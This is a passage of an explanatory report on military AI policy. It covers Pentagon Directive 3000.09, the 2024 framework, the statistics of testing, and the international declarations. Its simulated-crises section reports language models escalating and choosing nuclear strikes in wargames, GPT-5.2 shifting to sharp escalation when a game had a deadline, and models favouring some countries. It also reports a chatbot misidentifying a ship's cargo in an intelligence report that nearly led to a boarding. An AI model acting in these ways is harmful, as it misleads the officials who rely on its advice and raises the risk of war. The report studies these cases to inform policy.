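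The Soviet Union had built something similar in the 1980s, called Perimeter. If the system lost contact with Soviet leaders and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, officers in a bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but kept people in the bunker. One advantage of such a system is stability, because a leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a warning is false instead of firing before the missiles land.

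The main reply is that the United States can get this advantage in other ways. Its submarines at sea would survive a first strike, and officials can take over if the president dies. Britain, which has a much smaller force, keeps handwritten letters from the prime minister on its submarines, with instructions for the commander if the government has been destroyed.

The choice of trigger is also a problem. If the system responds to a warning of incoming missiles, it could start a war over a false alarm, with no one like Petrov to stop it. If it waits for nuclear explosions on American soil, false alarms are much less likely, but by then there is mostly no need to hurry, and a surviving official could give the order instead. An enemy or a third country might also try to fake the signal that triggers it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI centre in 2019 and was keen to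 use AI almost everywhere else, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

Supporters could answer that an automated response is still under human control because a president chose it. None of the pledges specifies when a human must decide, so most of them do not clearly exclude this reading. The British letters are also decisions made in advance, but a commander opens them only after trying to establish what has happened. An automated system would carry out the president's choice without anyone checking whether the attack was real.

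## Risk categories, testing and international declarations, 2023 to 2025

A promise that only people may order a nuclear strike covers one decision, but armed forces use AI for hundreds of other purposes. Officials need to know which of these uses require senior approval, what tests come first and who can grant an exception. Between 2023 and 2025, several governments wrote procedures covering these questions, and dozens signed declarations promising to use AI responsibly. Most of the procedures deal with one system at a time, so they address accidents better than escalation, which usually involves two sides.

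### What changed in Directive 3000.09

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved a new version of Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023. It is 24 pages long, up from 15, and Breaking Defense (2023) described it as clarifying procedure without adding major new limits. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office receives requests for senior review, told Breaking Defense and other outlets that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

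The Department of Defense kept the two rounds of senior approval but tightened some of the conditions. The 2012 directive limited how long an attack could last, and the new one also limits where it can happen. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved. Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must confirm that somebody will monitor it for changes that could make it fail, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

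The department loosened the rules elsewhere by exempting from senior review supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects such as incoming drones. The matching 2012 exemption applied only when people were on the base or vehicle under attack. The change makes sense for a navy that is buying uncrewed boats, but the case for letting these weapons fire by themselves is weaker because no crew will die if they wait for approval. An uncrewed boat that shot down a foreign drone in disputed waters could start a clash even though its weapon had never gone through senior review.

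The deputy secretary can still waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause no longer excludes the legal check. Another paragraph requires a legal review of every autonomous weapon, so the change may have little practical effect.

The directive's 2012 version required testing of the most novel weapons to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or "loss of control". The 2023 version replaces "loss of control" with interference by "unauthorized parties". This may be only a clarification, because the original drafters probably had hackers in mind. Read literally, though, the new wording leaves out a weapon that its own operators cannot stop. The directive deals with that case mainly by requiring clear procedures for switching a system off.

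The department also explained that, to minimise failures, officials must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. They need not seek the lowest possible risk by never firing. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, although it makes an under secretary responsible for research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Like the 2012 version, it does not mention escalation.

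Outsiders can't tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and reports that an official declined in January 2023 to discuss individual systems. Either the department had built nothing that needed review by then, or it had categorized its weapons so that none did. The 2023 directive should at least produce better records, because it calls for officials to document why they consider a weapon exempt. A new working group of lawyers, testers, policy staff and military planners can advise them on borderline cases.

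### Prohibited and high-impact uses

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered much of what Directive 3000.09 leaves out. It left AI in weapons to the directive and sorted other national security uses into categories. The framework took effect on 24 October 2024, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies.

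The framework prohibited nine uses of AI. Most of the prohibitions protected civil rights, for example by barring agencies from tracking people solely because they had exercised their right to free speech. Three were closer to the extreme risks of war. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight, could not circulate intelligence based solely on AI without a clear warning, and could not remove people from critical nuclear decisions. The prohibitions applied to agencies that used AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing these things, so an agency whose analysts gradually stopped checking a program's work might have drifted into a prohibited use without clearly breaking the rule.

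A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks, including risks to national security and international norms. The framework's examples included work on chemical, biological or nuclear materials that could unintentionally be turned into weapons, and malicious software that spreads by itself, damages critical infrastructure, or rewrites its own code without human oversight in ways that risk unintended behaviour. Such software is one of the likelier routes to loss of control, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover it because the directive excludes cyber weapons.

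Agencies could use AI for high-impact purposes only if they followed a set of minimum practices. They had to assess the system's risks and how it was likely to fail, test it in a realistic setting, train its operators, guard against excessive trust in it and keep monitoring it after deployment. Where feasible, someone who had not worked on the system had to evaluate it. Another category covered decisions about federal staff, such as hiring.

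| Category | What it triggers | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons that need senior review | Approval before development and again before fielding | Deputy secretary of defense, for urgent military need |
| Prohibited uses | A ban | Nobody, though a committee of senior security officials could amend the framework |
| High-impact uses | Minimum practices for assessment, testing, training and monitoring | The agency's chief AI officer, for up to a year at a time |
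| Uses affecting federal staff | The same practices, plus safeguards such as notice and a way to appeal | The agency's chief AI officer, for up to a year at a time |

To waive a minimum practice, a chief AI officer had to explain in writing why following it would increase the risks to safety or rights, unacceptably impede critical operations or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer had to tell the department's head and the president's national security adviser within three days, and could renew the waiver each year. Each department had to publish the number of waivers it granted. These were real checks, but the same officers were also supposed to remove barriers to the use of AI. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 gives the second permanent secretary a similar double role.

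Under the framework, agencies were not to use an AI system unless its benefits "meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks". This test is close to a comparison of expected losses and has the same weakness when nobody knows the probabilities. Agencies could describe benefits and risks in words where they had no numbers, but the framework contained no instructions for cases where experts disagreed about whether a disaster was possible.

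These categories lasted less than two years. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the memorandum behind the framework "and associated guidance". That wording almost certainly covers the framework, including its nuclear prohibition. The new memorandum also orders another rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

Staff may not follow guidelines even while they are in force. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with six tenets the Pentagon had set out in 2021, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would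 continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. The tenets came in a memo, which the audit's director said was different from a binding instruction. The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

### Six other governments

Of six other governments that use or are developing military AI, Japan has the clearest rule tied to severe harm. In June 2025 its defence ministry issued guidelines for the research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials classify a project as high risk if the AI can affect the equipment's destructive power, and high-risk projects go through legal and technical reviews. The ministry will not develop a lethal weapon that operates without any human involvement. The danger Japan names is a destructive weapon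 beyond human control, and it places the source of that danger in its own equipment. The guidelines handle uncertainty with categories instead of probabilities, and they bind the ministry's own projects. A category based on destructive power suits missiles better than software that might mislead a headquarters during a crisis.

The Netherlands and South Korea have addressed escalation most clearly through diplomacy. They launched the summit series on responsible military AI and sponsored the UN General Assembly's first general resolution on the subject, both of which cite escalation as a danger. South Korea also has a strong reason to automate its military, because it faces North Korea with a shrinking pool of conscripts.

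India, Canada and Australia have published principles about the quality of individual systems and the people responsible for them. India's 2024 framework for its armed forces lists reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. Canada's 2024 defence AI strategy is mainly a plan for adoption, though in an earlier policy Canada promised "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force. Australian defence researchers proposed five headings in 2021: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. None of these principles singles out severe or irreversible harm, gives a probability or sets a point at which a project must stop. Officials could consider a catastrophe under a heading such as safety, but the principles do not require them to.

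### What clean trials can prove

All these procedures rely on testing, whose limits can be calculated. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. When testers see no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make that result even less likely.

The bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

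| Clean trials | Failure rate that testers can rule out with 95% confidence | Time needed at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | More than 1 in 100 | 3 days |
| 3,000 | More than 1 in 1,000 | 30 days |
| 30,000 | More than 1 in 10,000 | 10 months |
| 3 million | More than 1 in a million | 82 years |

A ministry that wants to claim a failure rate below one in a million therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4.7 million in total. A weapon may well be safer than one in a million, but a short test programme can't show it. Trials are much better at revealing common faults. A weapon that fails once in 50 attempts has only about a 0.2% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure.

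The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. In the earlier example of a fleet with a shared software flaw, all 1,000 drones misfire on one day in 10,000. After 100 clean days, testers could point to 100,000 clean sorties and claim a failure rate below about 1 in 33,000, although the true average is 1 in 10,000. Sorties on the same day are not independent, because the flaw affects every drone at once. The testers therefore have only 100 independent trials, which can only rule out misfires on more than about 1 day in 33.

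Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms to correct faults and respond to a changing enemy. But each update produces a partly new system, and earlier failure-free trials may not apply to it. If engineers update the software every month, a team that runs 100 trials a day can complete only about 3,000 on each version. The directive's safety checks after each change are sensible, but they can't substitute for three million trials.

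The Department of Defense tells testers to use simulation whenever feasible, and a computer might run three million simulated engagements in a few days. But the results apply only to the simulated world. If the programmers left out sunlight reflecting off clouds, which the makers of the Soviet warning system of 1983 failed to foresee, more runs will not reveal the problem.

Engineers in other fields make credible claims about very rare failures. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They support that figure by studying how each part can fail and adding backups that should not all fail together, rather than by flying a billion hours. This is probably the best reply to the view that all low failure estimates are guesswork. The method is harder to apply to a neural network, because engineers can't yet break one down into parts with known failure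 rates, and a second copy of the same network offers no real backup. It is easier to apply to a simple mechanical limit, such as a fuel tank that holds only enough for 20 minutes.

### Enemies and encounters

An enemy chooses situations deliberately. Suppose a targeting program misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher only when the bus has a certain pattern of tape on its roof. The pattern might never appear in ordinary trials, so the program could pass three million of them. An enemy who discovered the pattern could then cause the error every time, and the failure rate could rise from close to zero in trials to close to 100% in war without any change to the program.

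The directive's tests against an adaptive enemy help with this, because teams that play the enemy can find weaknesses that random trials miss, and engineers can then fix them. When a team with limited time finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that a hostile state with years to look would also find nothing. Testers can't turn that result into a failure rate, because nobody knows what share of possible tricks the team has tried.

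Encounters between two countries' systems are even harder to test. If each system can be in any of 1,000 states, testing every combination once would take a million trials. A ministry can't run even one of these trials properly, because its rival keeps the software secret. It can test its own weapon against a guess at the rival's system, which may reveal dangerous behavior, such as moving closer each time the other system approaches. But the rival may change its software soon after the test, so the results may no longer apply.

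Ministries could still get more from the tests they run. GAO found that Pentagon-wide test policies did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. The policies for urgent purchases and software reflected some of these practices, but those for major weapons programmes largely did not. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's independent test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field, even though Congress had given it extra money for this work.

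### Declarations, summits and votes

Governments have some reason to agree on rules for encounters they cannot test. Most of their efforts since 2023 have been voluntary declarations.

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed its call to action. They listed unintended escalation among their concerns, and warned that adopting AI too late could bring military disadvantage while adopting it too early could cause inadvertent harm. The call contains no procedure for deciding which of these dangers is greater.

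On the last day of the summit, the United States released its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It published the final version that November, without the first draft's nuclear clause. Under the Declaration, states should test systems throughout their working lives and have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences. States should also be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off systems that show unintended behaviour. According to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari et al., 2026), a student report commissioned by the UN's disarmament research institute, relevant defence staff must also be able to audit how developers built a system. The report lists Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and every EU state among the signatories. China, Russia and India did not join.

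Like the American and NATO principles, these measures would do little about two weapons that provoke each other while working as designed. The Declaration acquired legal force in one country, the United States, where the 2024 framework ordered agencies to follow it when they used AI in military contexts. Trump apparently removed that order when he rescinded the framework's parent memorandum and associated guidance.

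South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, where about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". They warned that AI could contribute to miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. They also called for human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, much as the first draft of the American declaration had.

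According to Grantland and colleagues, 35 of the 85 states at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its document, "Pathways to Action". The United States and China did not sign, and Grantland and colleagues interpret the American refusal as a turn away from multilateral agreements. Support fell by roughly 40% between the second summit and the third, although some states may have objected to particular wording rather than to the whole effort.

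In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and it mentions the risks of miscalculation, escalation and an arms race. The Assembly also asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A year later it passed a follow-up resolution by a wide margin, despite opposition from the United States.

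The Assembly deals with autonomous weapons in a separate series of resolutions, none of which requires a state to change any weapon. It adopted the first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and raised concerns about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict. India and Russia voted against it.

| Date | Text | Support | Notable absentees or opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, The Hague | About 60 states | Russia, which was not invited |
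| November 2023 | Political Declaration, final version | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | China, Russia, India |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, Seoul | About 60 states | China |
| December 2024 | First general UN resolution on military AI | 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions | Russia, North Korea |
| December 2025 | Second general UN resolution on military AI | 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions | United States, Russia |
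| February 2026 | Pathways to Action, A Coruña | 35 of 85 states | United States, China |

By 2026, these efforts had wide support among states that were not leading military AI development, but much less among those that were. The United States led the Declaration and endorsed the Seoul blueprint but did not sign the A Coruña text. China signed the first summit's text but not those from the next two.

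### Voluntary norms or binding limits

Supporters of voluntary norms can point to their speed. The United States took nine months to turn its first draft into a declaration that dozens of states joined, whereas government experts in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without producing a treaty. In a declaration, states can also pledge things that outsiders can't check, such as good training or careful testing. States that already want to be careful get a common standard, which their ministries can turn into orders. If the technology changes, states can revise the text without reopening a treaty.

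Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, explain why verification is such an obstacle in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). They describe how inspectors enforced a Cold War ban on a class of Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside as a permitted class. Experts built a device that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nothing comparable exists for AI. An inspector with a copy of a weapon's neural network still could not prove how it would behave in a crisis, and researchers would not all accept the same evidence.

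Fujimoto and Benz favour arms control for military AI but concede that it may be too early for it. Private companies lead the development of AI, small teams can advance it without large facilities, and the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. For now, they point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of fixed limits. For example, a government might tell its rivals which kinds of autonomous system it will use near a disputed border, or agree with them on how to report an accident. Such measures can work between enemies because both sides benefit when accidents are not mistaken for attacks.

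One argument for binding limits is that governments can easily abandon voluntary ones, as when a single signature rescinded the American framework. A treaty is harder to leave and gives other states grounds for legal complaint if one breaks it. It can also reassure a government that would like to test carefully but fears that its rivals will not. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict.

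A ban on unpredictable weapons comes closest to addressing the extreme risks in this debate, but it depends on the same tests that can't rule out rare failures or enemy attempts to trick the weapon. A state could call its weapon predictable after 3,000 clean trials, and its rivals could neither confirm nor refute the claim. Treaties also expire. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, did so in February 2026, despite the two countries' decades of experience in counting missiles.

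Limits on conduct would be easier to check than limits on software, because neither side would have to reveal its code. Building on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, two states could agree that no armed uncrewed vessel may come within a set distance of the other's warships, whether a person or software is steering it. This rule would apply even when both sides' weapons worked as intended. It could not cover cyber weapons or warning systems, so it would not prevent every dangerous encounter.

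## Simulated crises and a false alarm, 2024 to 2026

Ministries can't test their software against a rival's secret systems. Since 2024, several teams of researchers have instead put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into invented crises and recorded what the models did. In September 2026, CNN reported a real near miss in which a chatbot had apparently misled the US military about the cargo of a Chinese ship. The experiments and the near miss show how AI could contribute to escalation, but not how likely a war is.

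### Two experiments from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight invented countries, with the same model playing all eight in any one game. Each game lasted 14 simulated days. On each day, the leaders chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The team ran ten games per model in each of three settings: one that began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident.

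"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a base version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. It scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated to some degree. In the setting with no initial incident, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. The models tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

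The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose. Fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike, so a rising average may reflect many more threats without any increase in violence.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with people. The researchers had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then gave the same crisis to OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. They compared how often the human and simulated teams chose each action, rather than using a single escalation score. The two groups made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and the instructions.

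The models were also poor at simulating disagreement among advisers. When the researchers had them simulate a team's discussion, the imaginary players kept up a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result. Such members would presumably change a real cabinet's decisions, so a ministry that used such a simulation to predict what a foreign government would do could be badly misled.

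Max Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider worked on both studies, so the studies aren't fully independent. The models are also long out of date. The results are now mainly useful as history and as a source of methods for testing newer models.

### Payne's nuclear games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested a later generation of models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and more than 300 turns in total.

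In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne measured escalation on a ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war, adapted from the work of Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist of the Cold War. The game sometimes randomly raised an action above the level the model had chosen.

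In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and accidents under the chance rule escalated two of GPT-5.2's lesser strikes to all-out war. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none made a concession or surrendered.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had deadlines. It was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them, but when it knew a game would end on a fixed turn, it escalated sharply and won 75% of the time. An officer who had tried the model only on open-ended problems could have concluded that it was cautious.

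The 95% figure probably represents 20 of 21 games. If the games were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to nearly 100%. That leaves little doubt that these models often used nuclear weapons under these rules. But Payne had no human teams play the same games, so the figure can't show whether people would have used them less often.

### Later tests and what they can prove

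*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to the wargame from an earlier study, and escalation fell substantially. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security were premature. Their result weakens the claim that such models are inherently prone to escalation, but it also means that whoever writes the instructions can affect how aggressive the advice is.

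In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen and colleagues asked seven models about some 400 foreign policy scenarios. Qwen2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also often suggested milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A user who asked about only one country would not notice this bias. Neither study repeats Payne's games with newer models, so his main figures still need independent confirmation.

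Such experiments can show that a tendency exists, how models compare under the same rules, and how a deadline or a reworded instruction changes their choices. Payne's games show that safety training does not reliably stop a model from choosing a nuclear strike. But every game starts with a crisis and offers nuclear weapons as an option, and using them harms nobody. A model may also treat the exercise as a game to win.

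The chance that a model's advice would lead to a real war depends on several probabilities that the games don't measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that nuclear powers have a 1 in 10 chance of a serious crisis each year, and that a model asked for advice in a crisis recommends a nuclear strike 95% of the time. Suppose also that the chance of a leader asking a model for advice, and the chance of the leader following a recommendation to strike, are each between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The yearly chance of nuclear use by this route then ranges from about 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the model's 95% would halve both figures, but the higher would still be 10,000 times the lower because of the uncertainty about the leader.

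### The Chinese ship

CNN reported the near miss on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the article, the false report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

The information about the ship's manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. A special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other.

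Four of CNN's sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it and that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped produce it and found the mistake.

The story has not been officially confirmed. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that all four sources were anonymous. Neither the Pentagon nor the Hawaii command answered CNN. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that Engadget also asked the Pentagon for comment and had received no answer by publication. The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* attributes the story to the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name, but none of the other accounts supports this. Many outlets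 ran the story, but they relied on CNN's reporting, so their number adds little to its reliability.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The retellings also differ on how the chatbot obtained the secret signals. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed them in, while Engadget reports that the chatbot combined them with public sources. If the analyst pasted secrets into a commercial chatbot, the failure was partly a security breach. If an official system already had access to the signals, the military had to some extent invited its staff to rely on it.

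One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* went further and invoked World War III. The evidence supports the narrower claim that armed Americans may have come close to boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds. Nobody knows how China would have responded.

An older case gives some reason for doubt. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none. The accusation angered China but did not lead to fighting, and it shows that intelligence staff made this kind of mistake long before chatbots. However, China had agreed to that inspection. A surprise boarding during a regional war would have been more dangerous, especially if the crew had resisted.

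AI seems to have made it easier for a guess to pass for finished intelligence. A colleague who read the analyst's rough notes might have asked where the nuclear claim came from. The second use of AI put the claim in the usual format, which made it look as if somebody had already checked it. Intelligence officials also told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, according to The Indian Express. One source said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Nobody has published a count, so the ship case can't be used to estimate an error rate.

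### Why the weapons rules did not apply

Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A chatbot that reads a ship's manifest is not a weapon system, and no weapon selected a target. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, made the same distinction when he spoke to the Daily Caller News Foundation for an article carried by The Western Journal. He called the tool a chatbot that "probably shouldn't have been used in the way that it was being used".

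The directive's main safeguard, human judgment over the use of force, would not have helped either, because human officers read the report, planned the operation and sent the aircraft. They could have made every decision themselves and still boarded the wrong ship. Promises to keep humans in control of a nuclear launch would also fail to prevent a mistake if those humans relied on a false report.

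A rule in the White House's 2024 framework came closer, barring agencies from circulating intelligence based solely on AI without a clear warning. Donald Trump did not rescind the framework until June 2026, so the rule was probably still in force that spring. Either the analyst ignored it or somebody decided that it did not apply. The second explanation is plausible because the report also drew on a manifest and intercepted signals, so somebody could have argued that it was not based "solely" on AI. A better rule would require a label whenever AI has supplied a claim that matters to the conclusion, and require someone to trace that claim to its original source before anyone acts on it.

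Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 recommends that staff check an AI system's advice against other sources. This is the right approach, but it would work only if the second source were independent, since a second chatbot given the same manifest could repeat the error. According to Hindustan Times, officials said the US government had no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

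### Horowitz's case for stability

A near miss doesn't show that AI makes nuclear war more likely overall. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that AI could raise or lower the risk, and that the evidence is too limited to tell which. He is a former Pentagon official who dealt with autonomous weapons, so he knows how carefully officials can work, but he may also be inclined to trust them to be careful.

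He disputes an assumption behind many of the warnings, that governments uncertain about AI will use it recklessly. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control of escalation. Both have good reason not to hand early warning to a program that might fail, so uncertainty could make them more careful.

A second assumption is that AI surveillance could help a country find its enemy's nuclear forces and destroy them in a surprise attack. Many analysts fear this because strategic stability depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after being hit first. Horowitz replies that an attacker must do more than find mobile missile launchers. It must also track them all at once, send their positions to its own weapons and hit the launchers before they move. Submarines are even harder to track, because underwater drones have little power and cannot communicate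 easily. An attacker would need very many sensors, even at known chokepoints.

Destroying all of an enemy's launchers in a surprise attack is very difficult. If the enemy has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The attacker should expect five to survive, any of which might destroy a city. At 99% per launcher, however, the chance of destroying them all is about 37%. Horowitz's argument is strong for the technology he describes, but a seemingly small improvement could matter a lot. He accepts that the danger would grow if AI, batteries and communications advanced faster than most experts expected.

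Another assumption behind the warnings is that an AI-driven conventional war could move so fast that leaders would adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launching as soon as they receive warning of an attack. Horowitz answers that war plans already account for rapid conventional defeat. He concedes that this is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on one could disable the other.

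In Horowitz's own theory, trust in a new technology goes through three stages. At first, people trust it too much. After accidents or disappointments, they may trust it less than it deserves. With experience, their confidence comes to match how well it works. The first stage is the most dangerous. Horowitz cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with none. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when their training and other fully accurate indicators contradicted it. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially likely to be overconfident.

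The risk in the second stage is that officers who distrust a good system may ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. A little distrust can still be useful in missile warning because it encourages people to check.

Horowitz expects governments to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident that their nuclear forces could survive an attack. The United States has that confidence, which may be why its officials have been wary of AI in the core of the nuclear system. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan have more reason to automate. Horowitz calls Russia's work on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, "admittedly a large caveat" to his view that states will avoid such weapons.

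### A reply to Horowitz

Horowitz's reassurance rests largely on the caution people apply to nuclear weapons. If CNN's sources are right, the ship case began on an analyst's computer, where nobody applied the standards of a missile warning centre. A confrontation that starts with a boarding could still come to involve nuclear forces. Senior officers, however careful, may then have to base their decisions on work that lower-ranking officers did in a hurry.

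The third stage may also be hard to reach. Pilots learn how far to trust an autopilot over thousands of flights, but companies replace their language models every few months, and officers may have to start learning again each time. Nuclear warning officers have hardly any experience to learn from, because real attacks have not happened and serious false alarms are rare. Horowitz recommends training, which could teach an analyst to check a manifest but can't teach a warning officer how often a new system will be wrong in a war.

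One state's confidence also cannot keep the peace alone. If AI surveillance makes the United States more secure, it may make China or North Korea less so, and Horowitz's own theory predicts that an insecure state will take greater risks. Its leaders' beliefs matter as much as the sensors' actual capabilities, because a government that wrongly thinks its launchers are visible may still fire early.

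Horowitz does not rule out these outcomes. He supports confidence-building measures, including an agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement to cover incidents with autonomous systems. His critics could support the same measures. He and his critics disagree more about how much danger to accept while people are still learning to use AI, and Horowitz gives no dates for his stages.

### Has any doctrine changed?

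There is no public sign that a defence ministry has changed a rule because of these experiments. The current version of Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023, before any of them. Britain issued JSP 936, which warns about plausible but wrong output from generative AI, in November 2024, after the first two experiments. Ordinary chatbot use had already made that problem familiar, so the warning is poor evidence that the experiments had any influence. The UN General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 mentions people's bias towards trusting machines, which researchers studied long before language models existed.

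The ship incident came too late to influence most of these texts. The Pentagon announced its plan to give its whole workforce AI tools in January 2026, before the incident. Trump signed NSPM-11 in June, after the incident but three months before CNN reported it, so its drafters may not have known about the ship. The memorandum still rescinded the 2024 framework, and with it the only American rule described here that required a warning on intelligence produced by AI.

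NSPM-11 orders a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, which gives the Pentagon a chance to respond to the case, but a directive limited to weapon systems would still not cover an analyst's use of a chatbot.

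## How China and Russia describe the risks, 2021 to 2026

China and Russia publish much less than the United States or Britain about how their own armed forces may use AI. Since 2021 China has issued several papers warning of escalation and of weapons beyond human control, but it has addressed those on military AI mainly to other governments. Russia agrees that people should control weapons but opposes nearly every proposed international rule on how they should do so. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, though their descriptions of the channel differ slightly.

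### China's 2021 position paper

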